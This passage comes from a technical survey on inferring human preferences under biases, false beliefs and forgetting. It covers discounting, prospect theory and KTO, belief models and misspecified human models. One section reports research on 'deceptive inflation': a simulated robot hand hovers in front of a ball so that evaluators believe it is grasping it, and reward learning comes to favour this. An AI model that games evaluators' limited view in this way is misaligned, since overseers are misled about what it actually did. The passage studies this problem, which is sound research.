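| First donut shop | 2 | 1.33 | – |
| Second donut shop | 3 | 0.90 | 6.00 |
| Café by the short route | 5 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Café by the long route | 6 | 1.43 | – |

Without discounting, both women value the café at 10 and the donut at 2. Alice, who is naive, sets off for the café by the short route, which passes the second donut shop. At its door the donut is worth more to her than the café, so she goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated, foresees that the short route would end with a donut, which is worth only 0.90 to her at the start, so she takes the long route.

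### Inferring the bias and the preference together

The learner observes only the path. It considers many possible people, each with a set of rewards, beliefs about which restaurants are open, a type (not discounting, naive or sophisticated), and values of k and β. Evans and colleagues give each of these unknowns a uniform prior and compute the joint posterior by enumeration, as described earlier. This posterior shows how the unknowns depend on one another.

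No simple preference explains Alice's path. If she wanted a donut, she would have gone to the nearer shop, and if she wanted the café, she would have kept walking. The learner therefore infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a donut, because she set off for it, but not by enough to resist the donut on the way. Beth's path similarly constrains k and the value she places on the café. If that value were high and k were small, she could have walked past the donut shop without giving in. If the learner allows for false beliefs, which the next section covers, Beth might also have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

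In another example, the learner watches one person take three walks. The person eats at the donut shop twice and goes to the café once, taking the same detour as Beth. The learner still assigns a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café, because the person may have given in to temptation on the donut trips and taken the detour to avoid it. This probability rises if the prior makes very erratic behaviour less likely. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the trip to the café as noise.

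Evans and colleagues wrote their agents as short programs in WebPPL, a language that can run Bayesian inference on them automatically. This makes it easy to add a bias, but the computation grows quickly. With ten possible values each for two rewards, k and β, there are 21,000 possible people, and the learner has to solve a planning problem for each. Ten possible beliefs about one restaurant raise the number to 210,000. That much computation is feasible for a few streets but not for most real tasks. The designer also has to specify each bias in advance. The learner will interpret any unlisted bias as noise, a preference or one of the listed biases.

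### Tests against human judges

Alice and Beth are fictional, so nobody can check the inferences against what they really want. Evans and colleagues instead asked people to interpret the same paths.

In the first experiment, 120 people had seen the walker go to the café on two earlier occasions. They rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation for Alice's path, and avoiding temptation for Beth's. In the second, 71 people saw one of the paths without this background and wrote their own explanations. The model and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations for each path. Both ranked temptation below false beliefs and a preference for one donut shop over the other. Temptation produces these paths only if the rewards fall in a narrow range.

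In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54% of them inferred a preference for the café. This is close to the model's 0.59, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so people may have been evenly split. The two numbers also measure different things, since the first is a share of people and the second is a single learner's degree of belief. The experiments show that people find such inferences natural, not that the inferences are correct. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgment.

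### Proposals that are hard to check

The same approach works for limits on people's effort. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model a user who accepts or rejects changes that an AI assistant suggests, for example to a computer program. A large rewrite may be an improvement but take too long to check. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the probability of acceptance is

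P(accept) = σ(κ × (ΔV − ρ × g(d))).

Here ΔV is how much more the user would value the new version, d is how far it is from the current one, g converts this distance into effort, and ρ is how much the effort matters to the user. The parameter κ plays the role of β.

With κ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and g(d) = d², a user has an 82% probability of accepting a small change (d = 1) worth 2, but an 8% probability of accepting a large change (d = 3) worth the same. A learner that ignores effort would treat a rejection of the large change as evidence that the user dislikes it.

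Zhu and colleagues also prove that the proposals that reveal most about ρ are ones the user will probably reject. If a change at distance d is worth d, the most informative distance in this example is about 3, where the user accepts 18% of the time. An assistant that always seeks acceptance therefore learns less about what its user can check. The evidence so far comes only from simulations.

### Prospect theory

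Biases also affect how people value risky outcomes. The best-known model of this is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 and extended in 1992. It replaces the reward of an outcome z with a subjective value, which depends on whether z is above or below a reference point z₀:

v(z) = (z − z₀)^α if z ≥ z₀,

v(z) = −λ (z₀ − z)^α if z < z₀.

In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with monetary gambles, the median values were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. Because α is below 1, each additional dollar matters a little less. Because λ is above 1, losses matter more than equal gains, which is called loss aversion. If the reference point is zero, winning $200 has a value of 106 and losing $100 has a value of −129. A person with these parameters would refuse a coin toss between the two, although it gains $50 on average. They would accept only if the prize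 were above about $251.

Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. It uses the function

Ω(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is between 0 and 1 for most people. With γ = 0.6, a 1% chance counts as 5.8% and a 99% chance counts as 91%. When a gamble has several possible gains, the weight of each is Ω of the probability of doing at least that well, minus Ω of the probability of doing better. For example, if someone has a 60% chance of winning $50 and a 20% chance of winning $100, the weights are 34% for the $50 and 26% for the $100. The coin toss above leaves these weights out.

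A learner can use prospect theory as a human model by replacing the reward in the noisy-rational formula with the weighted sum of subjective values. It would then expect people to refuse the coin toss, and would not conclude that they care little about money. The learner must know the reference point and the probabilities the person had in mind, which is realistic for laboratory gambles but rarely for comparisons of text. A single β may also not be enough. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted separate values of β for gains and losses, and found that people choosing between explicitly described gambles were far less consistent about losses.

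### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

The best-known use of prospect theory in training language models is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*. It learns from single responses that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable, so it does not need comparisons. The method works as follows:

1. The outcome is r, the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is to give the response than the starting model was.
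2. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the trained model's own responses, which is the KL divergence between the two models. KTO uses a rough estimate of it.
3. The value is λ_D × σ(b(r − z₀)) for a desirable response and λ_U × σ(b(z₀ − r)) for an undesirable one. The setting b, which the paper calls β, controls how quickly the value levels off. It is not a rationality coefficient.
4. Training adjusts the model to make the average value as high as possible.

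KTO uses the S-shaped function σ instead of prospect theory's power function, because the power function makes training numerically unstable. It leaves out decision weights, because people do not see the probabilities of a language model's possible responses. It also has no loss aversion by default, since λ_D and λ_U are both 1. It therefore keeps only the reference point and the S shape from prospect theory.

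The next table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems (GSM8K) and difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The baseline, direct preference optimization (DPO), learns from comparisons.

| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a curve like DPO's | 42.5 | 43.2 |
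| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with undesirable responses counting double | 47.0 | 30.5 |

The reference point and the S shape both help. But the setting in the last row, which is closest to human loss aversion, performs much worse than the default. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones, and that loss aversion may help in tasks such as preventing toxic output.

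The S shape may also work for a reason unrelated to human psychology. An answer that contradicts the model's estimates has a large influence under the Bradley-Terry loss but a small one under KTO, where a desirable response with b(r − z₀) = −5 has about 1/38 the influence of one at the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this protects the model from mislabelled examples, but can also make it ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

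### Later evaluations of KTO

Later results for KTO are more modest. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) compared KTO with DPO on programming. KTO was ahead on five of seven scores, but never by more than 1.2 percentage points. The labels depended on whether the code passed its tests, not on human perception.

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) tried to add the decision weights that KTO leaves out. Language models usually improve more when they train on fresh responses from the current model than on stored responses. They argue this is because fresh responses better match how people perceive what the model is likely to produce. For training on stored responses, they propose limiting how much the probability of each word can differ between the trained model and the reference model, and regularly updating the reference model.

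In tests on following instructions, models trained on fresh responses had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as those trained on stored ones. The two changes closed this gap for KTO, DPO and another method. However, most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, and only the other change, the limit on probabilities, represents decision weights. The paper also assumes, without measurements, that people distort the probabilities of a model's responses in the same way as the probabilities of winning money.

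### Correcting a bias or serving it

Evans and colleagues use a psychological model to remove the effect of bias and recover the preference behind it. KTO also uses a psychological model, but it maximises value as people perceive it, so its objective includes any distortion in that perception.

Suppose Alice uses an app that suggests where to eat, and she marks the donut shop as desirable whenever she is standing outside it and wants to go in. KTO would train the app to suggest donuts. A learner like that of Evans and colleagues would infer that she prefers the café and might suggest the long route to it.

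Which of these is better for Alice depends on whether she would agree that the donut was a mistake. Evans and colleagues assume that the undiscounted reward is what a person really wants, but the formula does not prove this. It is even less clear whether loss aversion is a mistake. If losing $100 really makes someone more unhappy than winning $200 makes them happy, a system that corrected for loss aversion would make them worse off.

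KTO also takes much less compute. It needs no planning and no reward model, and its main overhead is one more pass through the network to estimate the reference point. But it does not infer a particular person's biases or maintain a posterior over what they want. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that people almost certainly judge text differently from money.

### Consistent errors of an unknown kind

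Sometimes a designer expects people to make consistent mistakes but does not know which ones. The noisy-rational model cannot learn these mistakes from behaviour if the reward is known, because it treats each mistake as independent of the others. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of someone who takes a slow route to work four days in a row. The model still predicts the fastest route on the fifth day.

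Their alternative applies the formula to whole policies. The prior probability of a policy π is

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the policy's expected return. Good policies are more likely, but each person has one policy and keeps to it, so past actions help to predict future ones.

Suppose for simplicity that there are only two policies. One takes the fast route 90% of the time and has a prior probability of 88%, and the other takes the slow route 90% of the time and has a prior probability of 12%. Before the first day, the predicted chance that the person takes the slow route is 20%. After the person has taken it once, the prediction rises to 54%, and after four times it rises to 90%. Under the noisy-rational model, the prediction would stay at 20%.

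The full distribution covers every possible policy, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate it with a neural network that takes 1,000 random numbers as an extra input. Each set of numbers produces a different policy, and training makes the policies successful and varied. They then sample 50,000 policies, simulate a game with each, and train a second network to predict the next action from the earlier ones.

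The new model was tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the noisy-rational model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The new model predicted them almost as well as behaviour cloning, which trains a network to imitate recorded human players in the same kitchen. It needed no such recordings for training and adapted to each player within a game of about three minutes.

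This comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of the recorded actions were "stay", where the player did nothing. A model with no information about the goal of the game also scored well just by predicting "stay". When the researchers left these actions out, the noisy-rational model did better, though the new model and behaviour cloning still beat it.

The method replaces human data with computation. Training for one kitchen took about 50 million simulated steps, and the designer must be able to simulate the task. The method also assumes that people are close to optimal, and the experiments gave the model the correct reward. To infer the reward, a learner would need a distribution over policies for every candidate reward function. It would also have to determine whether the commuter takes the slow route out of habit or for the view, a problem that a later section discusses.

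### Learning to predict choices from data

With enough data, a designer can train a model to predict human choices without specifying any bias. The choices13k dataset contains 13,006 choices between gambles, each with answers from at least 15 people. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) reports that simple machine-learning models trained on this dataset predict people's decisions well, and so does a language model fine-tuned on it.

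Language models without this training do much worse. Liu, Geng and colleagues asked several of them to predict people's choices in 9,831 of these problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of choosing the gamble with the highest average payoff, and 0.61 with people's actual choices. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were less rational but mostly no more accurate, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities.

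The researchers also asked language models to infer people's preferences from their choices. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human participants, because both tend to assume that people choose rationally. This is a further reason for caution about using human judges to test a learner, since a learner that overlooks the same bias as the judges will seem to be right.

These models were from 2024. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs, where people show biases. Even when models choose as people do, the causes may differ. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that language models matched people's overall choices in tasks that involved learning from experience, but did so by relying heavily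 on the most recent outcomes.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 recent models on choices between a standard product and a more expensive, better one. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the better product when the prompt presented the purchase as a treat or an upgrade rather than a practical necessity. People do this too, and according to the theory the researchers tested, the reason is that they pay less attention to price and more to quality. In the ten models where the researchers could measure these changes in attention, only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type showed both. A learner that used such a model to interpret people's purchases could therefore predict the effect of the prompt correctly and still be wrong about how much people care about price.

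### Predicting a choice and explaining it

Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that predicting a decision, giving a plausible reason for it and explaining it are separate achievements that each need their own evidence. A model can predict that people will refuse a gamble without representing why, because loss aversion, risk aversion, inattention and noise could all produce the same refusals. A language model can then give a convincing reason for the refusal, whether or not that reason influenced the choice.

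Wang proposes that anyone who claims to explain a decision should first state what the explanation is about, such as loss aversion or attention. They should then choose a test that a system would fail if it only predicted choices and made up reasons for them. For loss aversion, a suitable test would change the reference point, for example by describing the same outcome as a loss instead of a gain.

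Reward inference needs a human model that gives the probability of a choice for each possible reward function, whereas behaviour cloning gives only the probability of a choice in each situation. A behaviour-cloning model trained on Alice's lunches would predict she will eat donuts, but it would contain no reward function that a learner could infer. To train a predictor that takes the reward as an input, researchers need choices from people whose rewards are already known. Researchers can get such choices by assigning people a goal, as in the calibration experiments described earlier, but they then have to assume that people have the same biases when pursuing their own goals.

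## Modelling what the person believes and cannot see

People also choose badly because they are misinformed. An annotator who thinks Jacob Zuma is still South Africa's president will pick the wrong answer when asked who holds the office, even without any bias about delays or losses. To interpret that choice, a learner needs a model of what the annotator believes.

### Choosing by one's own beliefs

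Let b(s) be the probability that the person gives to state s of the world, and r(s, a) the reward of action a in that state. The noisy-rational formula then becomes

P(a) = exp(β Σ b(s) r(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Σ b(s) r(s, a′)),

where the sums inside the exponentials run over states and the sum in the denominator runs over actions a′. The person tends to pick the action with the highest expected reward, but works out that expectation with their own probabilities, which may be wrong.

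Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The loss is 1 for treating a healthy patient, M for missing a heart attack, and 0 for a correct decision. If the doctor assigns probability p to a heart attack, treating lowers the expected loss by pM − (1 − p). With β = 1, the three doctors in the table would all treat the patient 73% of the time.

| Doctor's belief p | Cost of missing a heart attack, M | Advantage of treating |
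|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 | 1.8 − 0.8 = 1 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 |
| 80% | 1.5 | 1.2 − 0.2 = 1 |

A learner cannot tell these doctors apart, however often it observes them making this decision. If the test results imply a probability of 20% and the learner assumes that the doctor knows this, it infers that M is 9. If the doctor misread the results and believes the probability is 80%, that estimate is six times the true value.

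### Why uncertain decisions reveal more

A learner can do better by watching decisions about many patients. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021), the source of the heart attack example, shows that this works only if some of the cases are uncertain.

A doctor who makes no random mistakes treats a patient whenever p is at least c = 1/(1 + M). For the three values of M in the table, the thresholds are 10%, 25% and 40%. If it were always clear whether a patient had had a heart attack, all three doctors would make the same decisions. But only the first would treat a patient with a 15% probability of a heart attack, and only the third would refuse to treat one with a 30% probability. Laidlaw and Russell give a similar example about quarantine. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly reliable negative test, but people disagree about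 a traveller with some symptoms and no test because they weigh public health against freedom differently.

They prove that

ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions are enough to estimate c to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Here p_c measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, 74 decisions are enough to get within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738. If every case is clear-cut, no number of decisions is enough.

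A noisy-rational doctor's rate of mistakes would reveal M even in clear-cut cases. Laidlaw and Russell consider this unrealistic, because a doctor would not randomly leave some obvious heart attacks untreated. They instead model a doctor who uses only part of the evidence, such as blood pressure and heart rate. If it is known which evidence the doctor uses, the learner can calculate each patient's probability from that evidence alone, and the formula above still holds. Otherwise, the learner must also infer which evidence the doctor uses, and halving the error can take about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. The proof in this case also needs a further technical condition.

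All these results assume that the doctor's probabilities are correct given the doctor's evidence, and that the learner knows those probabilities. A doctor with M = 3 who believes the probability is 25% whenever it is really 10% sets the same threshold as an accurate doctor with M = 9. The learner can therefore infer what the doctor wants from uncertain cases only if it already knows what the doctor believes.

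### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People who judge an AI system's behaviour may be wrong about what it did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched videos and sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it. Their positive feedback then rewarded the wrong behaviour.

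Suppose holding the ball is worth 10 and hovering in front of it is worth 0, but the two look the same on video. An evaluator who sees such a video and is 90% sure the hand is holding the ball values the video at 9. If a real attempt succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise visibly fails, the evaluator values real attempts at 5.4 on average and hovering at 9. Training therefore favours hovering, although real attempts are worth 6 on average and hovering is worth 0.

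Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the general model. The evaluator sees observations o and believes with probability B(s | o) that the sequence of events s produced them. If G(s) is the total reward of those events, the evaluator values the observations at

V(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s),

and compares two sets of observations by the noisy-rational formula, with V in place of the reward. Ordinary training assumes that evaluators see everything, so it learns how good behaviour looks to them.

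Lang and colleagues prove what can go wrong as a result. They assume unlimited comparisons, and that the same events always produce the same observations. Suppose the policy that looks best is not really the best one. Compared with a truly optimal policy that looks worse, it must have at least one of two faults:

- *Deceptive inflation.* It looks better, and evaluators overestimate it by more.
- *Overjustification.* Evaluators underestimate it by less, but it performs worse.

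The hovering hand is an example of the first fault. Lang and colleagues illustrate the second with a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Neither definition requires the system to intend to deceive anyone.

A learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs can use V(o) in its likelihood, but this does not always identify the reward. In the robot example, the learner would know that 0.9 times the value of holding plus 0.1 times the value of hovering equals 9. The true values, 10 and 0, fit this equation, but so do 0 and 90, which would again train the robot to hover. A second camera that shows the gap between hand and ball would resolve this ambiguity.

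Lang and colleagues characterise this remaining ambiguity and show that some tasks have none. In those tasks, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Lang and colleagues also ran four small simulations of an agent that installs software. A learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three of them, and ordinary training found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback had left the reward ambiguous.

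### Belief models

In a complex environment, nobody has a probability in mind for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a story is scary. Their belief model has four parts:

1. the features that matter to the person;
2. the "ontology", which gives the actual strength of each feature in every possible behaviour;
3. the person's feature beliefs, which are the strengths they perceive in what they are shown;
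4. the valid rewards, meaning any limits known in advance on how much the person values each feature.

The person rates a behaviour by multiplying the perceived strength of each feature by the reward for that feature and adding up the results. The behaviour's true value is the same sum with the actual strengths. The learner infers the rewards from the ratings, then applies them to the actual strengths.

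Lang and Forré give the example of a child who rates four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Only rewards of 2 for non-linear storytelling and −1 for moral lessons fit stories 2 and 4. Given those values, story 1 implies a reward of −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3 implies a reward of 1 for scariness. The learner can now predict how much the child would enjoy any story whose features are known.

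A belief model is complete if each possible behaviour has the same value under all the valid rewards that fit the feedback. Without story 3, the model in the example is incomplete, because the ratings contain no evidence about scariness. It becomes complete again if the learner knows in advance that the rewards for scariness and moral lessons are always opposite.

A learner can infer what a person values even if the person does not perceive everything correctly. Suppose a programmer rates several pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. If they notice no flaws in the other pieces, their ratings do not depend on how much they mind flaws, so a reward function that favours flaws fits the ratings as well as the true one. If they notice a flaw in another piece, the learner can infer from that rating how much they mind flaws. But the learner also has to model the fact that they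 missed the first flaw, or it will treat their good rating of that code as evidence that they don't mind flaws.

The learner is unlikely to know the person's belief model exactly. Lang and Forré prove that the learner can use a different model if it "covers" the true one, meaning it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the true model allows. If the covering model is also complete, any valid reward that fits the ratings in that model gives the correct value to every behaviour.

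The guarantee remains theoretical because nobody has shown how to build such a model. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activations of a very capable language model as the features, since earlier research found that many human concepts correspond to linear patterns in these activations. To imitate what the evaluator perceives, they would prompt the model to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal. A model that answers as the programmer would may still have activations that reflect the flaw the programmer missed. They ran no experiments and leave to future work what happens when a model covers the true one only approximately.

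### Inferring what someone has forgotten

A person may have seen the relevant fact and forgotten it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model this with a simulated user in a T-shaped maze. The user looks at an object in a room at the bottom, then has to walk to the matching object at one end of the crossbar. At every step, the user forgets each stored sighting of the object with probability θ. The user forms beliefs by applying Bayes' rule to the remaining memories and chooses actions by the noisy-rational formula.

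The user's strategy takes this forgetting into account. With perfect memory, the user looks once and goes straight to the goal. At θ = 0.4 the user looks for longer, and at θ = 0.7 the user sometimes turns round to check again. At θ = 1 the user doesn't look and picks a side at random. A learner that assumed perfect memory might infer that the user who turns round likes the room at the bottom.

To infer θ, Zhu and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo. Like Markov chain Monte Carlo, it represents the posterior by samples, but it updates them after every action instead of starting again:

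1. Keep a list of possible values of θ, each with its own set of simulated memories.
2. When the user moves, add the new observation to every simulated memory and delete old sightings at random, at the rate θ.
3. Work out what someone with each memory would believe, and how likely they would be to take the action that the user took.
4. Give more weight to the memories and values of θ that made this action likely.

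Suppose the only candidates are θ = 0 and θ = 0.7, both equally likely, and the user turns back one step after seeing the object. A user who remembers the object turns back 2% of the time, and one who has forgotten it turns back 60% of the time. With θ = 0.7, about 70% of the simulated memories have lost the object, so the chance of turning back is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.02, or 43%, compared with 2% for θ = 0. The probability of θ = 0.7 therefore rises from 50% to 96%. If θ is 0.7, the probability that this user has forgotten the object is 99%.

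In the simulations, the learner chose among 11 values of θ between 0 and 1. The error of its average estimate fell by 90% within 45 steps and was 0.0087 after 100 steps. Zhu and colleagues also trained an assistant that could remind the user of the object or, for a larger penalty, tell them where to go. It rarely intervened when θ was 0.3 or less. It gave many more reminders to moderately forgetful users. When θ was 0.9 or more, it mostly gave directions, because those users would soon forget a reminder.

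These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold. The simulated users followed the learner's model of memory, and the learner knew how the maze worked and what the users wanted. To infer preferences as well, the learner would need a separate strategy for every combination of reward function and θ. Each strategy takes so long to train that Zhu and colleagues computed the strategies for the 11 values of θ in advance.

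### Watching someone who is still learning

Other people hold false beliefs because they have not yet had enough experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of someone who tries several genres of film before finding that they like thrillers most. How much a recommendation system can infer from these choices depends on how the person learns.

The paper's weaker assumption is that the person has "no regret", meaning that their average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks to zero over time. The system can then learn which option is best by guessing that it is the one the person chose most recently. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from these guesses is at most 1 more than the person's own. But the system cannot always learn anything else. Someone who watches only thrillers has no regret whether they enjoy nothing else or like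 every genre equally.

The stronger assumption is the one described earlier, that the person makes noisy-rational choices from estimates that approach the true rewards. Such a person keeps choosing the other options now and then, and how often they do so shows how much they like them. The system counts how often the person has picked each option and inverts the noisy-rational formula:

R(a) = (1/β) × (ln p(a) − average of ln p),

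where p(a) is the share of choices that went to option a and the average is over all options. If someone watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%, and β is 1, the estimated rewards are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. The early, uninformed choices distort these estimates, but they make up a smaller share of the data as time goes on. If the person's own errors add up to no more than a multiple of √T over T choices, the system's errors also grow roughly in proportion to √T, so the average error approaches zero.

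The bound is loose for options that people rarely choose, and the system has to know β. The assumption also excludes people who never try the genre they would like best, since their estimates would stay wrong. The paper proves its results mathematically and leaves open how well a system can match the person's eventual choice probabilities.

### Letting a language model build the belief model

In the work described so far, researchers decided in advance which beliefs and goals to consider. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose them for any short story or description of behaviour. The name refers to "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people think and want.

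The language model first picks out what the person did and what was happening around them. It then proposes a small model of the person's mind, with a few possible values for each unknown, such as two things the person might believe. It also estimates each probability that Bayes' rule requires. For a belief b, the calculation is

P(b | s, a) ∝ Σ P(a | b, g) P(b | b₀, o) P(o | s) P(b₀) P(g),

where s is the situation, a is the action, and the sum covers the person's possible goals g, earlier beliefs b₀ and observations o. The first factor is the choice rule from the start of this section. The others describe how the person came to hold the belief.

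If the answer is still too uncertain, the method adds another unknown or an earlier moment in the story. It keeps a new unknown only if the gain in certainty is worth the extra computation. In one test question, Kavya, a florist, sees fresh roses in the shop. A monkey damages them without Kavya knowing, and Kavya starts to arrange them in a bouquet. The first model left out the arranging and gave a 50% probability that Kavya believed the roses were fresh. The method then added this action and Kavya's goal of making a beautiful bouquet. A florist with that goal would be unlikely to use roses they knew were damaged, so the action is evidence that Kavya wrongly believed they were fresh.

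On five sets of such questions, AutoToM answered 80.9% correctly on average. GPT-4o, the language model it used, answered 63.4% correctly on its own. When researchers specified the unknowns by hand, accuracy was 82.7%, so automating that step lowered accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points. AutoToM's gain over the language model alone may be smaller with a stronger model.

Most of the questions used to test AutoToM come from artificial stories with known answers, and it infers beliefs and goals in words, not a numerical reward function. It stops when it is confident, even though it may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that it sometimes misses a relevant unknown, and that the language model's probability estimates can be inaccurate when several explanations are similar. AutoToM uses those estimates as its model of the person, and GPT-4o has overestimated how rationally people choose between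 gambles. If GPT-4o makes the same error here, AutoToM will attribute a careless choice to a false belief or an unusual goal.

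## How much a wrong human model damages the inferred reward

No human model describes people exactly, so a developer needs to know how much an error in the model distorts the inferred reward. More feedback does not remove the distortion. The damage ranges from negligible to worse than learning nothing, depending on the error, and researchers disagree about how much damage is typical.

### Why more data does not help

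Suppose response B is better than response A by 1, but A is longer. As in an earlier example, half the time annotators pick the longer response without reading, and otherwise they follow the Bradley-Terry model. They pick A with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.269, or 63%. A learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that A is better by 1 and that B is better by 1. The table shows the probability it assigns to the false hypothesis, that A is better, after typical sets of answers.

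| Answers for A | Answers for B | P(A is better), plain Bradley-Terry | P(A is better), shortcut included in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 88% | 11% |
| 19 | 11 | 99.97% | 0.6% |
| 63 | 37 | over 99.999999% | under 0.00001% |

The general rule follows from the law of large numbers. Let q stand for the real probabilities of the answers, and P(· | R) for the probabilities that the human model predicts under reward function R. With each answer, the log-odds of R₁ against R₂ grow on average by

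KL(q ‖ P(· | R₂)) − KL(q ‖ P(· | R₁)).

The posterior therefore concentrates on the reward function whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the real answers. If the human model is wrong, this may not be the true reward function. In the example, the divergence is 0.022 for the hypothesis that A is better and 0.291 for the truth, so the log-odds move towards the false hypothesis by 0.269 per answer.

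A more flexible learner has the same problem. If the gap between A and B can take any value, the posterior settles on a gap of 0.55 in A's favour, because the Bradley-Terry model then predicts that people pick A 63% of the time. That prediction is exactly right, so more answers to the same question would not reveal the error. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, similarly describe a learner with unlimited data as settling on a reward function for which its human model predicts the behaviour it observes.

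### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the damage for a range of simulated biases. The values of an ideal planner satisfy the Bellman equation

V(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)],

where the maximum is over actions a and the sum is over next states s′. Chan and colleagues created each bias by changing one part of this equation.

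| Part of the equation | Bias | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Noisy rationality | Replace the maximum with an average that favours better actions |
| Probabilities | Illusion of control | Raise each probability to the power n, then rescale |
| Probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Multiply each probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome), then rescale |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Use ln(1 + r) for gains and −c ln(1 + \|r\|) for losses |
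| Sum over time | Focus on the most intense moment | Use the larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV |
| Discounting | Short-sightedness | Lower γ, or plan only h steps ahead |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Divide r + V by 1 + kV |

For example, a person with an illusion of control of n = 2 treats an 80% chance as 94%.

The simulated people acted in 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and three unknown rewards. Each reward could take four values, which gave 64 candidate reward functions, few enough for exact Bayesian inference. The error measure was log loss, the negative logarithm of the posterior probability of the true reward function. A learner that gives all 64 candidates equal probability has a log loss of ln 64, or 4.16.

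### When inference is worse than no inference

When the learner assumed that a biased person was noisy-rational with β = 10, its log loss could be higher than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. This happens when the learner becomes confident in the wrong reward function. If it gives the true reward function a probability of 0.1%, its log loss is 6.9. Using the wrong model increased log loss by much more than the differences in log loss between biases that the learner modelled correctly.

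Chan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a gridworld that has one reward at the top and another at the bottom. A person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to the bottom reward because the top one is beyond that range. A learner that assumes noisy rationality also assumes the person considered both, so it infers that the bottom reward is not much smaller than the top one. Mistakes about the choice set can do similar damage, as an earlier section described.

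An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid the worst errors. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias with the wrong parameters had a much lower log loss than one that assumed noisy rationality. Assuming the wrong type of short-sightedness also beat assuming noisy rationality. This was true when the learner assumed a low discount factor but the person planned a fixed number of steps ahead, and vice versa.

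Log loss is a harsh measure because it depends only on the probability the learner assigns to the person's exact reward function. A learner that favours a nearly identical candidate can score as badly as one that favours the opposite. The results therefore do not measure how badly a system would act on the inferred reward.

### Why a bias can be informative

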